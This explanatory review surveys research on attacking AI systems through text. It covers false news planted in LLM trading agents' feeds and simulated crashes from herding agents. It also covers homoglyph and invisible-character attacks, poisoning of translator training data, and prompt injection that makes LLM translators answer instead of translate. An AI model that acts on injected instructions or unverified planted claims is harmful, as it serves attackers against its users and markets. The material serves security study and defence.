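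Two short news templates, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the trading model's decision in every run on all 15 stocks. The ten runs per stock were nearly identical and add little independent evidence, so Wang and Saxena count each stock once. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 78–100% for the share of stocks on which the decision changes.

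A separate test used 22 templates modelled on real market events. News about regulation and legal trouble succeeded 67% of the time, and vague market talk 26%. When these texts changed a decision, the agent took the intended action 87% of the time. Most of the other changes cancelled a planned purchase in response to bad news, which still suits an attacker who wants less buying. Good news generally worked better than bad. A false report of strong earnings succeeded 71% of the time, and one of weak earnings 22%. The agent usually had no shares to sell, so bad news often left it doing nothing, as before, while good news could prompt a purchase.

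The financial results were much less dramatic. The attacker could choose the direction of the trades, but whether those trades lost money depended on the market. Wang and Saxena ran the agent for two months on six stocks, with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of borrowed money for each. Each piece of false good news led to purchases of about $16,000. A steady campaign of false good news left the victim $1,309 better off on average, largely because one stock, Micron, did very well. A campaign of false bad news cost the victim $309 on average.

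The attacker in this study cannot trade, which they would have to do to profit. Other people can do both, such as those described by the University of Colorado (2025), who bet against the company Farmland Partners before publishing a false report about it.

### Credibility, position and model size

When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent phrasing from the arrest story, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. They conclude that the agent responds more to surface signs of credibility than to the claim. The evidence is thin, because they tried each template on only one stock, with five runs per wording. One of the phrases they treat as a source also mentions a trading halt, when an exchange suspends trading in a stock. That phrase adds information to the story, so removing it weakens the claim as well as its credibility.

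Lu and Zhang (2026) found in *The Corroboration Illusion* that the named source made no difference in a related test. They planted false articles in a news collection that small language models searched before estimating the probability of future events. Five articles moved one model's estimates by about 0.21 on average, whether their labels named a major news agency, an obscure website or a common publisher. The two findings are compatible because Lu and Zhang replaced one publisher label with another, while Wang and Saxena deleted words from the story itself. A model's output may not depend on the label but still change when the text mentions an investigator.

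The attacks' success also depended on what the agent already planned to do. False indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy and its real indicators supported the purchase. False reports of concrete events changed 69% and 100% of decisions in those two situations, respectively. None of the attacks changed the agent's decision when it already owned the stock, but this isn't evidence of resistance, because the false stories encouraged it to sell and it was already going to.

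A conservative trading setting reduced the attacks' average success rate to 28%, from 70% with an aggressive one. Under the conservative setting, attacks never worked on the three stocks the agent would have held, but they worked 70% of the time on the two it planned to buy.

Larger models resisted some kinds of text. GPT-4o never acted on false indicators or false agreement between sources, probably because they conflicted with the real data in its input. Concrete false events, which nothing in that data contradicted, still succeeded in 93% of runs. GPT-5 had almost the same overall rate as GPT-4o (45% compared with 44%), but false events succeeded less often (43%) and false indicators more often (60%). Each comparison used only five templates and five stocks, and the study included none of the strongest models available when it appeared.

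In most of the tests, a marker identified the injected text as adversarial. In a test of 12 templates, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never acted on the marked items, but it acted on the same items in 46% of runs when they appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the feed. Marking the injected text can therefore make a model look safer than it is, although the items' move to the top of the feed may also explain part of the difference.

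Adding up to 240 other headlines did not weaken the attack, but these were general market headlines, and none denied the false story. Someone would probably deny a false report of an arrest, and Wang and Saxena have not tested how an agent responds to seeing both the report and the denial.

### Does a team of agents resist better?

Wang and Saxena also tested teams of agents that ended with the same trader. In a chain, a news analyst reported to a risk reviewer, who reported to the trader. In a star, three analysts reported separately to a coordinator, whose summary went to the trader. In a debate, three analysts exchanged views over two rounds, and the trader read the whole discussion.

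In tests on eight stocks, false news changed a single agent's action 75% of the time. The rate was 28% for the chain, 9% for the star and 74% for the debate. The false story appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run, so even the star did not filter it out. Wang and Saxena think the coordinator's cautious summary in the star gave the trader less reason to act. In the debate, the analysts' exchanges made the story look like a consensus.

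A team that hardly ever traded would also score well. The researchers checked for this by comparing decisions without an attack. The star agreed with the single agent on all eight stocks, but only one of those decisions was to trade. The study also didn't test how the star reacts to a true report of an arrest. A coordinator that plays down every dramatic story would stop false ones but also miss true ones, so the 9% isn't evidence that it can tell true stories from false ones.

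### Attacks from inside the operator's system

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker with far more access, who can alter what passes through the operator's own system, including its news feed, instructions, memory and account records. They tested two kinds of LLM agent on about 100 Nasdaq stocks over one month, with $5,000 and no trading fees. The flexible agent chose its own tools, while the procedural agent followed fixed steps of analysis, decision and execution.

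The flexible agent gained 11.6% with genuine news, 7.8% without news and 5.3% with false news, so false news was worse than none. The procedural agent gained 5.8% with false news, which Yan and colleagues describe as close to its normal result. However, that comparison includes no clean run for this agent, and its clean runs in their other experiments gained only about 1%.

False account records did more damage. When the procedural agent's records always showed that it owned shares, it kept selling. This built up a large short position, which loses money when prices rise, and the agent lost 61% of its capital. The flexible agent's records hid the shares it had bought, so it kept buying more. It happened to gain 9.8%, more than without the attack, because the share price rose.

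The tables give one figure per condition with no margin of error, and one month is a short time to judge a trading strategy. An intruder with this much access might also be able to place orders directly. The experiments are therefore more useful for showing how an internal error spreads than for estimating how often such an attack would happen.

### Can a filter recognise false news?

Wang and Saxena argue that no filter can separate false from true news by content alone. A false report of an arrest can have the same words and structure as a true one, and the difference lies in the world, not in the text. If the two texts are identical, the argument is plainly right. In general, false and true stories may differ somewhat in style, and a filter can use that difference:

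$$P(\text{block}\mid\text{false}) - P(\text{block}\mid\text{true}) \;\le\; D(F,T)$$

The left side is the share of false stories the filter blocks minus the share of true stories it blocks. On the right, $F$ and $T$ describe how often each text appears among false and true stories, and $D$ measures how much $F$ and $T$ differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no texts in common. If an attacker imitates real news perfectly, $D$ is zero and no content filter can do better than chance.

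Lu and Zhang tested a filter that measured how predictable each article was to a language model, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable. It removed every false article while blocking 5% of genuine ones. When the researchers made the writing program choose its words more randomly, the filter caught only 31% of the false articles while still blocking 5% of genuine ones, and the attack remained just as persuasive. Because the filter detected a writing style rather than falsehood, it would also miss a lie written by a person.

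The University of Colorado likewise reports that genuine financial articles focus on accounting more often than fake ones. An average difference like this can help identify careless forgeries, but a short post offers less text to judge, and a forger who knows the pattern can copy it.

The claim that no filter can work is therefore too strong for existing fakes but reasonable for a careful attacker. Wang and Saxena support it with an argument and the small wording test, but they did not test any filter on real breaking news. Filters can also block true stories. If 100 out of 100,000 dramatic reports are false, a filter that wrongly blocks 5% of true reports would stop about 5,000 of them while catching at most 100 false ones.

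### Checking source, corroboration and position size

A source check has to verify where an item came from rather than trust the publisher's name on it. Lu and Zhang tried accepting only the 2,000 most common publishers in their collection. This stopped false articles from unknown sites, but when they put an accepted publisher's name on the same articles, the estimate crossed 50% towards the attacker's side in 77% of eligible cases. A verified web domain, a signed feed or a filing in the US regulator's database is harder to fake. Even then, a signature proves only who published a claim, not that the claim is true. A strict source rule would also delay the trader's response to genuine early reports, which often have no official confirmation.

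Corroboration helps only if the sources are independent. Lu and Zhang had a model make a separate forecast from each article and then took the median. With one false article, the attack succeeded in 18% of cases, close to the rate for random changes. With five, most of the roughly seven forecasts were based on false articles, and the rate rose to 52%. Ten websites that copied the same post should therefore count as one source.

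Waiting for a second source costs a fast trader money, but a trader who acts once a day may lose little. *Track or Follow?* (2026) studied trading agents that read web news. For 81% of news items, the period used to measure the price reaction had ended before the agents could first trade, and the news text added no detectable value to the trading signal. By contrast, news brought a large benefit in the simulation by Rizvani and colleagues, so operators would need to measure what fast access to news is worth in their own systems.

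A limit on position size reduces the loss from false news even when the agent believes the story. The agent in Wang and Saxena's simulation had $20,000 of buying power and spent about $16,000 of it after receiving a false news item. If a rule capped trades based on unverified news at 10% of buying power, or $2,000, a 5% fall in price would lose the trader $100 instead of $800. If the story were true and the price rose by 5%, the trader would give up $700 of profit. The limit has to cover all unverified news together, because eight separate posts at $2,000 each would allow $16,000 of trades in total. Wang and Saxena recommend limits of this kind but have not tested them.

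The program that enforces the limit should run outside the language model and take its figures from the broker's records. In the TradeTrap experiment in which the agent lost 61%, the trading records remained correct, and only the agent's view of them was false. A limit based on the correct records could have stopped the short position from growing.

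## When does one deceived trading model become a market event?

A retail agent that sells 300 shares on a false report costs its owner money but barely moves the price. A market event requires many traders to make the same mistake at about the same time. Suppose 1,000 agents each trade 300 shares. If each one independently buys or sells with equal probability, most of the orders cancel out and the typical imbalance is about $300\sqrt{1000} \approx 9{,}500$ shares. If they all sell on the same headline, the imbalance is 300,000 shares.

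LLM agents can easily end up on the same side of a trade, because many read the same feeds and run on the same few models. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models in an experimental market relied more on a share's underlying value than people did and did not produce large bubbles. But their strategies varied less, so fewer of them would take the other side when the shared reasoning was wrong. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

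When many sell orders arrive together, they use up the best bids, and each further sale gets a lower price. Traders who see a sudden fall often withdraw their bids until they know the reason, which leaves even fewer buyers. Trend-following models then take the lower price as input and predict a further fall, and stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level, add to the selling.

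The selling normally stops because traders who think the price is too low start buying, position limits leave some agents with little to sell, the exchange pauses trading, or somebody denies the story.

### Hoaxes and crashes in real markets

| Event | Size | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Emulex hoax, August 2000 | $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, over half the share price | Mostly the same day |
| Flash Crash, May 2010 | About 9%, nearly $1 trillion | Mostly within the hour |
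| Hijacked Associated Press account, April 2013 | About $136 billion in three minutes, roughly 1% of the S&P 500 | Within minutes |
| Fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, May 2023 | About 0.3% of the S&P 500 | Within minutes |
| False tariff-pause headline, April 2025 | S&P 500 swung from a loss of over 4% to a gain of over 3% | Most of the gain vanished within about half an hour |

In the Emulex hoax, a former employee of a press-release distributor sent out a false release in Emulex's name, and news services repeated it. The hoax did not depend on trading programs that could read text. Nasdaq halted trading, and Emulex denied the story. The shares recovered to close within about 7% of the previous day's price, but this did not help people who had sold near the bottom. The hoaxer, who had bet on a fall, made roughly $240,000.

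In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. Wang and Saxena, in their study of false news, point out that a supervised trading desk had three minutes to spot the hoax, while an agent can act before anyone looks. Many commentators blamed the fall in prices on programs that scanned Twitter, and its speed fits that explanation. But we can't tell from prices alone which sellers had read the tweet and which, human or automated, sold because prices were dropping. The same uncertainty applies to the image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread through accounts with paid verification badges until the local fire department denied it.

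The 2025 headline apparently grew out of a misreported television interview, so it may not have been a deliberate attack. Broadcasters and news services repeated it before the White House denied it, and both people and trading programs bought stocks. Two days later the president announced a real 90-day pause, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%. A trader who ignored all such reports after the first headline would have missed that gain.

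The Flash Crash began without any false report. According to a joint investigation by two US regulators, a fund company's program was selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. It sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders then began passing the contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. An automatic five-second pause at the futures exchange gave buyers time to return, and the futures recovered. A London trader later pleaded guilty to spoofing in the same market, but researchers dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash.

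### How three language models reacted

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents and the code of the seven that had released it. None of the designs can halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none checks both where a news item came from and whether a second source confirms it. None of the seven releases enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. The releases also cannot place real orders, so anyone who connects one to a brokerage account could add limits then.

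To find out what harm the missing limits might do, the researchers first tested how three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) would trade. Each model managed 300 shares of one of three large companies. The 108 situations varied in the stock's recent price changes and in whether the position was new or losing money, and half included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. Each model responded to each situation three times.

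With the report, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the report, Luna never traded, and Gemini sometimes bought after a price fall and sometimes sold. Even without the report, DeepSeek sold 89% of the time when the price had just fallen 6% and the position was already losing money.

The researchers then replayed four real hoaxes, adapting the Emulex release to the test companies. All three models sold every time on the Emulex release. DeepSeek and Gemini also sold on the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report in at least 90% of cases. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 answers to those two hoaxes, usually on the grounds that the news needed confirmation. But it was inconsistent, since it usually sold on the equally unconfirmed report of an investigation.

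Testing a model on an old hoax can make it look safer than it is. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and in most of the others it recognised the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases. An attacker would write a new story, which the model could not recognise from its training data.

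### How 400 agents caused a crash

The simulated market traded one share, worth $100 throughout, for one hour. Its price changed every second according to

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \lambda_t\,(B_t - S_t) + \text{noise},$$

where $B_t$ and $S_t$ are the shares bought and sold in that second. The price impact, $\lambda_t$, began at $0.0004 per share and could rise fivefold after a volatile minute, to imitate buyers withdrawing. Other traders, who knew the share's true value, bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price fell below it.

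These numbers allow a rough check of the results. If someone sells $r$ shares a second, the price should settle where the value traders buy shares at the same rate, at a discount of about $r/80$ dollars. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the discount should be $2.50. In the simulation the price fell 2.6%.

Four hundred agents with 300 shares each also owned 120,000 shares in total, but they sold them much faster. Each agent decided once every four minutes, at staggered times, following the decisions measured for one of the three models. Each had a 14/15 chance of seeing the headline. If all who saw it sold within one four-minute cycle, they would sell about 467 shares a second, producing a discount of $5.83. The average simulated fall was larger, about 9.6%, presumably because the orders came in bursts and $\lambda_t$ rose.

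Wang and Saxena defined a flash crash as a share price falling at least 5% below the share's value. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs. The rate rose to 92% with 200 agents and 100% with 300 or more, and the other two models gave similar results. With 400 agents, the agents' owners lost an average of 5.2% of their holdings. An attacker who had bet on a fall could profit without breaking into any agent.

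The result for 200 agents depends heavily on buyers withdrawing. The rough calculation gives a fall of only about 2.9%. When the researchers kept $\lambda_t$ constant, none of the runs with 200 DeepSeek agents crashed, but all the runs with 400 still did.

The agents could also worsen a crash without an attacker. In another test, a large seller unconnected to the agents pushed the price down 9.2%, about as much as in 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell 17.3% because they sold as it dropped. With Gemini agents the fall was 10.8%, and with Luna agents it did not change. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the fall reached 35.9%.

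### Which limits stopped the fall?

The researchers tested three controls and a version of the trading pause that US exchanges apply to individual large stocks. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| | Fake headline | Large outside seller |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 12.9% |
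| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic order freeze | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and limits together | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The exchange did not pause trading in any of 300 runs with the headline. It keeps trades within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes, and pauses trading only if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. The exchange did pause trading when the large outside seller pushed the price down, but the agents still deepened that fall.

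The automatic freeze worked better because it compared each fall with the share's normal movements. It stopped the agents' new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell within a minute by more than three times the usual standard deviation. No language model was involved, so a false story could not prevent the freeze. It also stopped some trading unnecessarily, halting the DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times in a calm hour and the Gemini agents 2.4 times.

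The position limit held each agent to 300 shares, and the loss limit stopped an agent from trading after it had lost 3% of a full position. The loss limit could not fully prevent the crash after the headline, because agents sold before they had lost anything. Agents that breached the loss limit kept their shares. When the researchers instead used a stop-loss, which sold an agent's shares at the same 3% threshold, 400 of 450 runs ended with the price down by more than half, because each sale pushed more agents past their thresholds.

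Requiring a second source for news worked perfectly only because no second source in the simulation repeated the false story. In the Emulex and tariff cases, news services did repeat it. When the check failed for half of the 400 simulated agents, the headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs. The freeze and limits prevented a crash even at that failure rate.

### What the simulation assumes

The most important assumption is that hundreds of agents own the same stock and trade on nearly the same schedule. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of one to ten minutes, the share of headline runs with 400 agents that ended in a crash dropped from 100% to 13%. With 600 agents on these varied cycles, the share was 97%. Varying the schedules therefore raises the number of agents needed to cause a crash but doesn't remove the risk.

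The agents also sold their whole positions in one order, as the models had done. A broker's software could split such orders. Splitting each order into four prevented crashes with 200 agents, but with 400 the market still crashed every time. Giving the agents five different investor personalities had a similar effect. It reduced the crash rate to 4% with 200 DeepSeek agents but left it at 100% with 400.

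The simulated stock resembled a thinly traded one, in which selling $12 million of stock over ten minutes moves the price by 2.6%. In markets up to ten times deeper, the number of agents needed to crash the price rose roughly in proportion. If this trend continued, crashing a stock 100 times deeper would take about 30,000 agents, each holding $30,000 of it. Popular stocks are therefore hard to crash this way, and few agents are likely to own an obscure one. Small stocks that are briefly popular with retail traders would be the most exposed. A false story that encourages buying might work on more stocks, since agents need only cash to act on it, but the simulation did not test one.

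How many real agents would see a particular post is just as uncertain, because the probability of 14/15 is only the share of the reviewed designs that use news at all. When the headline reached only half of the DeepSeek agents, 200 agents never caused a crash but 400 always did. The models also could not look for a denial, although denials helped to end the price moves in the real hoaxes. On the other hand, the simulated value traders always knew the share's true value and kept buying. Real buyers might wait for a denial first, which could make the fall deeper than in the simulation.

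Wang and Saxena checked whether the measured decisions were a fair substitute for live ones. In ten runs with 200 agents, Luna decided for each agent separately during the ten minutes after the headline. Nine runs crashed, the same number as with the measured decisions. This result supports their model of how the agents decide, but not their assumptions about who owns the stock or who reads the news.

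### How many people use trading agents?

The American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts in 2026. According to finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026), over 150,000 customers had opened agentic trading accounts by the company's autumn conference, and their agents used Robinhood's tools nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account a day, but some may be price checks rather than trades. Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump* gives the broker 28.7 million funded customers, so about one in 190 had such an account. Interactive Brokers and Public.com have also opened their platforms to agents.

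Financial companies use agents more widely but mostly more cautiously. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes an October survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Seers (2026) cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms used agentic AI. None of these figures measures the share of trading that agents carry out, which the simulation would need.

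### What regulators said in 2026

The Bank of England's concern about AI in financial markets has grown quickly. Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reported that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told members of Parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in those markets at the time. In April 2026 the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank was using simulations to study whether agents might sell together and deepen a fall.

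In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they responded alike to the same triggers. She said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is studying which features of agents cause them to act alike through *Project Logos* (2026), a simulated market run with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank.

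*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. None of these warnings reports a crash caused by LLM agents.

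In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the US House of Representatives sent the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 13 questions about agentic trading. They asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk that agents would herd or act on manipulated information and prompt injections, and whether it had required limits on positions or order sizes. They also noted that, in their disclosures, brokers deny any responsibility for supervising or auditing customers' agents.

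An SEC rule already requires brokers with market access to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. But a credit limit would not necessarily stop the simulated crash, because each agent sells only shares its customer owns. A broker would have to notice that hundreds of agents were selling the same stock at once, and even then it would see only its own customers' orders.

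## How can text be altered so that translation and analysis systems misread it?

The look-alike letters and hidden clauses that misled a news-trading program can also mislead other systems that process text, such as translation services, moderation filters and programs that screen job applications. These systems work on a coded version of the text, while people read the version on the screen. An attacker looks for changes to the coded version that readers can't see or will ignore.

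### From letters to tokens

A computer stores each character as a number. A Latin "a" and the identical-looking Cyrillic letter have different numbers, and some characters have a number but no visible shape. Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model then looks up a set of learned numbers for each token, so it never receives the shapes of the letters.

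Suppose a tokeniser's list contains "garden", "gar", "den", "gad", "ren" and the individual Latin letters. It always takes the longest piece that fits, and replaces any character not on the list with an "unknown" token.

| Change | What a reader sees | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | garden | garden |
| Two letters swapped | gadren | gad + ren |
| Cyrillic letter for the "a" | garden | g + unknown + r + den |
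| Invisible character in the middle | garden | gar + unknown + den |

Most readers would understand all four. The model learned the meaning of "garden" from many sentences, but it has to infer the meaning of the other three from fragments, one of which, "den", has a different meaning.

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) replaced one letter of "paypal" with its Cyrillic lookalike, and Google Translate rendered the result in Russian as the word for "father".

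Many newer language models have no "unknown" token. Their tokenisers can instead break any character into bytes, the units computers use to store text, so a Cyrillic letter placed inside an English word reaches the model as a token that rarely occurs there. The model still receives enough information to identify the character, and a large model may have learned to restore the intended word.

### How much may a text change?

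For a digital image, a researcher can limit how much each pixel changes. The nearest equivalent for text is edit distance, the number of characters that someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Edit distance is a poor guide to meaning, because a one-letter change can reverse what a sentence says, as in "The bridge is now safe" and "The bridge is not safe", while a complete rewording can keep the original meaning.

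To check that an altered text still means the same as the original, researchers either ask people, which is slow, or score the similarity with another language model, which may make the same mistakes as the model under attack. In translation, if the alteration changes a sentence's meaning, a different translation is correct and the attack has failed.

Invisible characters avoid the problem because the reader sees exactly the original text. The only limit needed is on how many the attacker inserts.

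### Typing errors

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three neural translators on misspelled text. They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with one made by a person. These are the scores from German to English:

| Translator | Correct text | Two letters swapped in each word | One wrong key in each word | Human errors |
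|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

The tests altered much of the text. The swaps affected every word of four letters or more, and the human errors, taken from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing, replaced about 40% of the words. Google Translate's score on German with human errors fell from 38.7 to 18.6. Correcting the text first with Google's spell-checker raised the score to 25.0. In Czech, the spell-checker made the translation slightly worse because it often offered a long list of corrections and the researchers always accepted the first.

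The scores measure fragility rather than the success of an attack, because nobody chose these errors to deceive a model. But a writer can exploit that fragility without any computation. Korean travellers have posted reviews warning about lodgings abroad in distorted spelling, so that other Koreans could understand them but the host's translation program couldn't translate them.

Training on misspelled text helps somewhat. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that it recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points that a translation system had lost to human errors. The same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a collection of informal Reddit comments.

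### Copying a commercial translator

An attacker who chooses which errors to introduce can do more damage with fewer of them. Choosing well requires a gradient, but a commercial translator returns only its translations. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) got around this by copying the translators of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences and trained their own model on the German it returned, at an estimated data cost of as little as $10. Each copy scored within 0.6 BLEU points of the original on the main test.

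They then attacked the copies as white boxes. Because words are discrete, the program uses the gradient to rank the available replacements. For position $i$ in the sentence it looks for the token

$$\arg\min_{e' \in V}\; e'^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i} L_{\text{adv}},$$

where $V$ is the list of tokens, $e'$ stands for the learned numbers of a candidate and $e_i$ for those of the current token. The attack loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$, is small when the translation contains the error the attacker wants. The product estimates how much each swap would change that loss. Because the estimate is rough, the program tries the 50 best candidates at every position and keeps the one that works best.

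In one test, researchers altered English sentences to turn a word in the German translation into its opposite. The attack succeeded on 77–88% of sentences against the copies, changing 10–13% of the tokens. Of those successes, 22% also worked on Google, 23% on Systran and 12% on Bing, or about 19%, 18% and 10% of the original sentences. The researchers barred the program from inserting the wanted mistranslation or its synonyms, but this doesn't guarantee that the altered English kept its meaning. In one example, raising a temperature from 100°F to 102°F barely altered the meaning of the English, but Google's German translation gave it as 22°C, which is about 72°F.

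Universal perturbations worked better. One phrase, added to the end of any text, made Bing's translation leave out both the phrase and whatever came after it in 76 of 100 tests. A reader who knows only German would see no sign that anything was missing. However, Wallace and colleagues designed and tested this attack only for Bing.

They also tried a defence in which the translator sometimes returns a slightly different translation, chosen to push a copy's training in the wrong direction. At its strongest setting, this reduced the attack transfer rate from 38% to 27%, but it also lowered translation quality and required the service to generate 100 alternatives for each sentence.

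### Characters that readers can't see

Boucher and colleagues did not need a copy of the model or its gradients. They used four kinds of change: invisible characters, look-alike letters, control characters that display text in a different order from how it is stored, and characters that a backspace removes from the screen but not from the data. In one example, a sentence on the screen read as a request to send money to account 1234, but the French translation gave the account as 4321.

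Their program searched for the best places to make the changes:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathrm{lev}\big(T(x),\,T(p(x))\big) \quad \text{with at most } \beta \text{ changes}$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $p(x)$ is the altered text, $T$ is the translator and $\mathrm{lev}$ is the edit distance between the two translations. The program started with 32 random sets of changes, combined them over up to ten rounds and kept whichever set changed the translation most. This took about 350 trial translations per sentence.

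The main test used 500 sentences and an English-to-French model released by Facebook. Translation quality fell with every added change. Boucher and colleagues also attacked the live services of Google and Microsoft, but used only 20 sentences because of the cost. Inputs made for one service also worked on the other.

*Fall of Giants* (2021) reports that criminals were already exploiting this weakness in 2018, when a security company discovered phishing emails that used invisible characters inside malicious links to get past Microsoft's filters for Office 365.

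Altered text can also mislead search engines. Google returned no results when Boucher and colleagues searched for "The meaning of life" with 250 invisible characters added, compared with about 990 million for the ordinary phrase. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later used unusual text encodings to control which results Google and Bing returned for particular searches.

### Planting false translations

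Translation systems learn from pairs of matching sentences, many of which developers collect from websites that publish the same page in two languages. An attacker can publish such pages too. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) took correct German–English pairs containing "help refugees" and changed the English to "stop refugees". They put the false pairs into copies of news pages from the United Nations refugee agency and ran Bitextor, a program developers use to extract sentence pairs. With a strict quality filter, it accepted 35% of the false pairs and 42% of the correct ones. The filter is designed to remove bad translations, but the false pairs were accurate except for one word.

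The researchers then trained a copy of the German-to-English system that had won a leading competition in 2019. Its 29.6 million training pairs included 6,356 in which "immigrant" was translated correctly. The researchers added false pairs that used "illegal immigrant" instead, then counted how often the trained system produced that exact phrase for sentences that didn't contain it.

| False pairs added | Success rate |
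|---|---|
| 512 | 0.9% |
| 1,024 | 15.6% |
| 2,048 | 53.0% |
| 4,096 | 87.3% |
| 8,192 | 96.4% |

The system's general BLEU score hardly changed, so an ordinary quality test would not reveal the attack. If the extraction program accepts 35% of false pairs, an attacker who wants 4,096 in the training data has to publish about 11,700. Xu and colleagues think dozens of web pages could hold the 4,096. They assumed a crawler would collect the pages, since crawlers regularly archive blogs that anyone can create.

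Rare phrases are easier targets because the training data contains fewer correct translations to offset the false one. In a training set of about 200,000 pairs with no correct examples of the phrase, 16 false pairs were enough for the attack to succeed around 60% of the time.

The effect of poisoning also depends on the stage of training. Many developers first train a model on general data and then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set for a particular job. When Xu and colleagues poisoned only the first stage, fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate to 3% at most. But 32 false pairs in the fine-tuning data of the prize-winning system gave a success rate near 80%. A company that fine-tunes a translator therefore benefits most from checking its fine-tuning data.

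The attacker may not need matching sentence pairs, because developers also create training data by having a model translate target-language text back into the source language. *Putting words into the system's mouth* (2021) planted target-language sentences containing a harmful word that the backward translation tends to leave out. The word then appears only on the target side of the resulting pair, which teaches the translator to add it.

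### What works on translators since 2025?

These results come from systems that developers have largely replaced. Google moved its translation service to its Gemini language models in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. The 2020 and 2021 success rates don't apply to the new service, although the methods may still work.

Large language models seem to cope better with strange characters, though they still misread some. In the headline tests by Rizvani and colleagues, look-alike letters hurt a small financial model far more than the reasoning model o3. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) tried to make exam questions that students could read and chatbots could not. The popular models recognised many look-alike characters and restored the originals, so the researchers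 asked a model about each candidate and kept those it failed to identify, such as one variant of the digit 7 that most of the models didn't recognise. Anyone who can query a model can search for such characters in the same way.

Translators built on language models are also open to prompt injection, where they may follow an instruction in the input when they should translate it. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) built tests for this in all the language pairs of a 2024 translation competition. The inputs are questions preceded by a request to answer them instead of translating them. A correct translation of a question is also a question, so an answer is easy to recognise.

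In February 2026 users found the flaw in Google Translate. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model*, describes entering a question in Chinese, followed by a request in English to answer the question in the translation. The service named the capital of France, added two and two, and identified itself as a large language model trained by Google. One question worked only about half the time. Several readers could not reproduce the result, and others got it on a desktop computer but not on a phone, perhaps because Google was serving different models to different users. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) traced the behaviour to the service's new Advanced mode and reported that switching to Classic mode avoided it.

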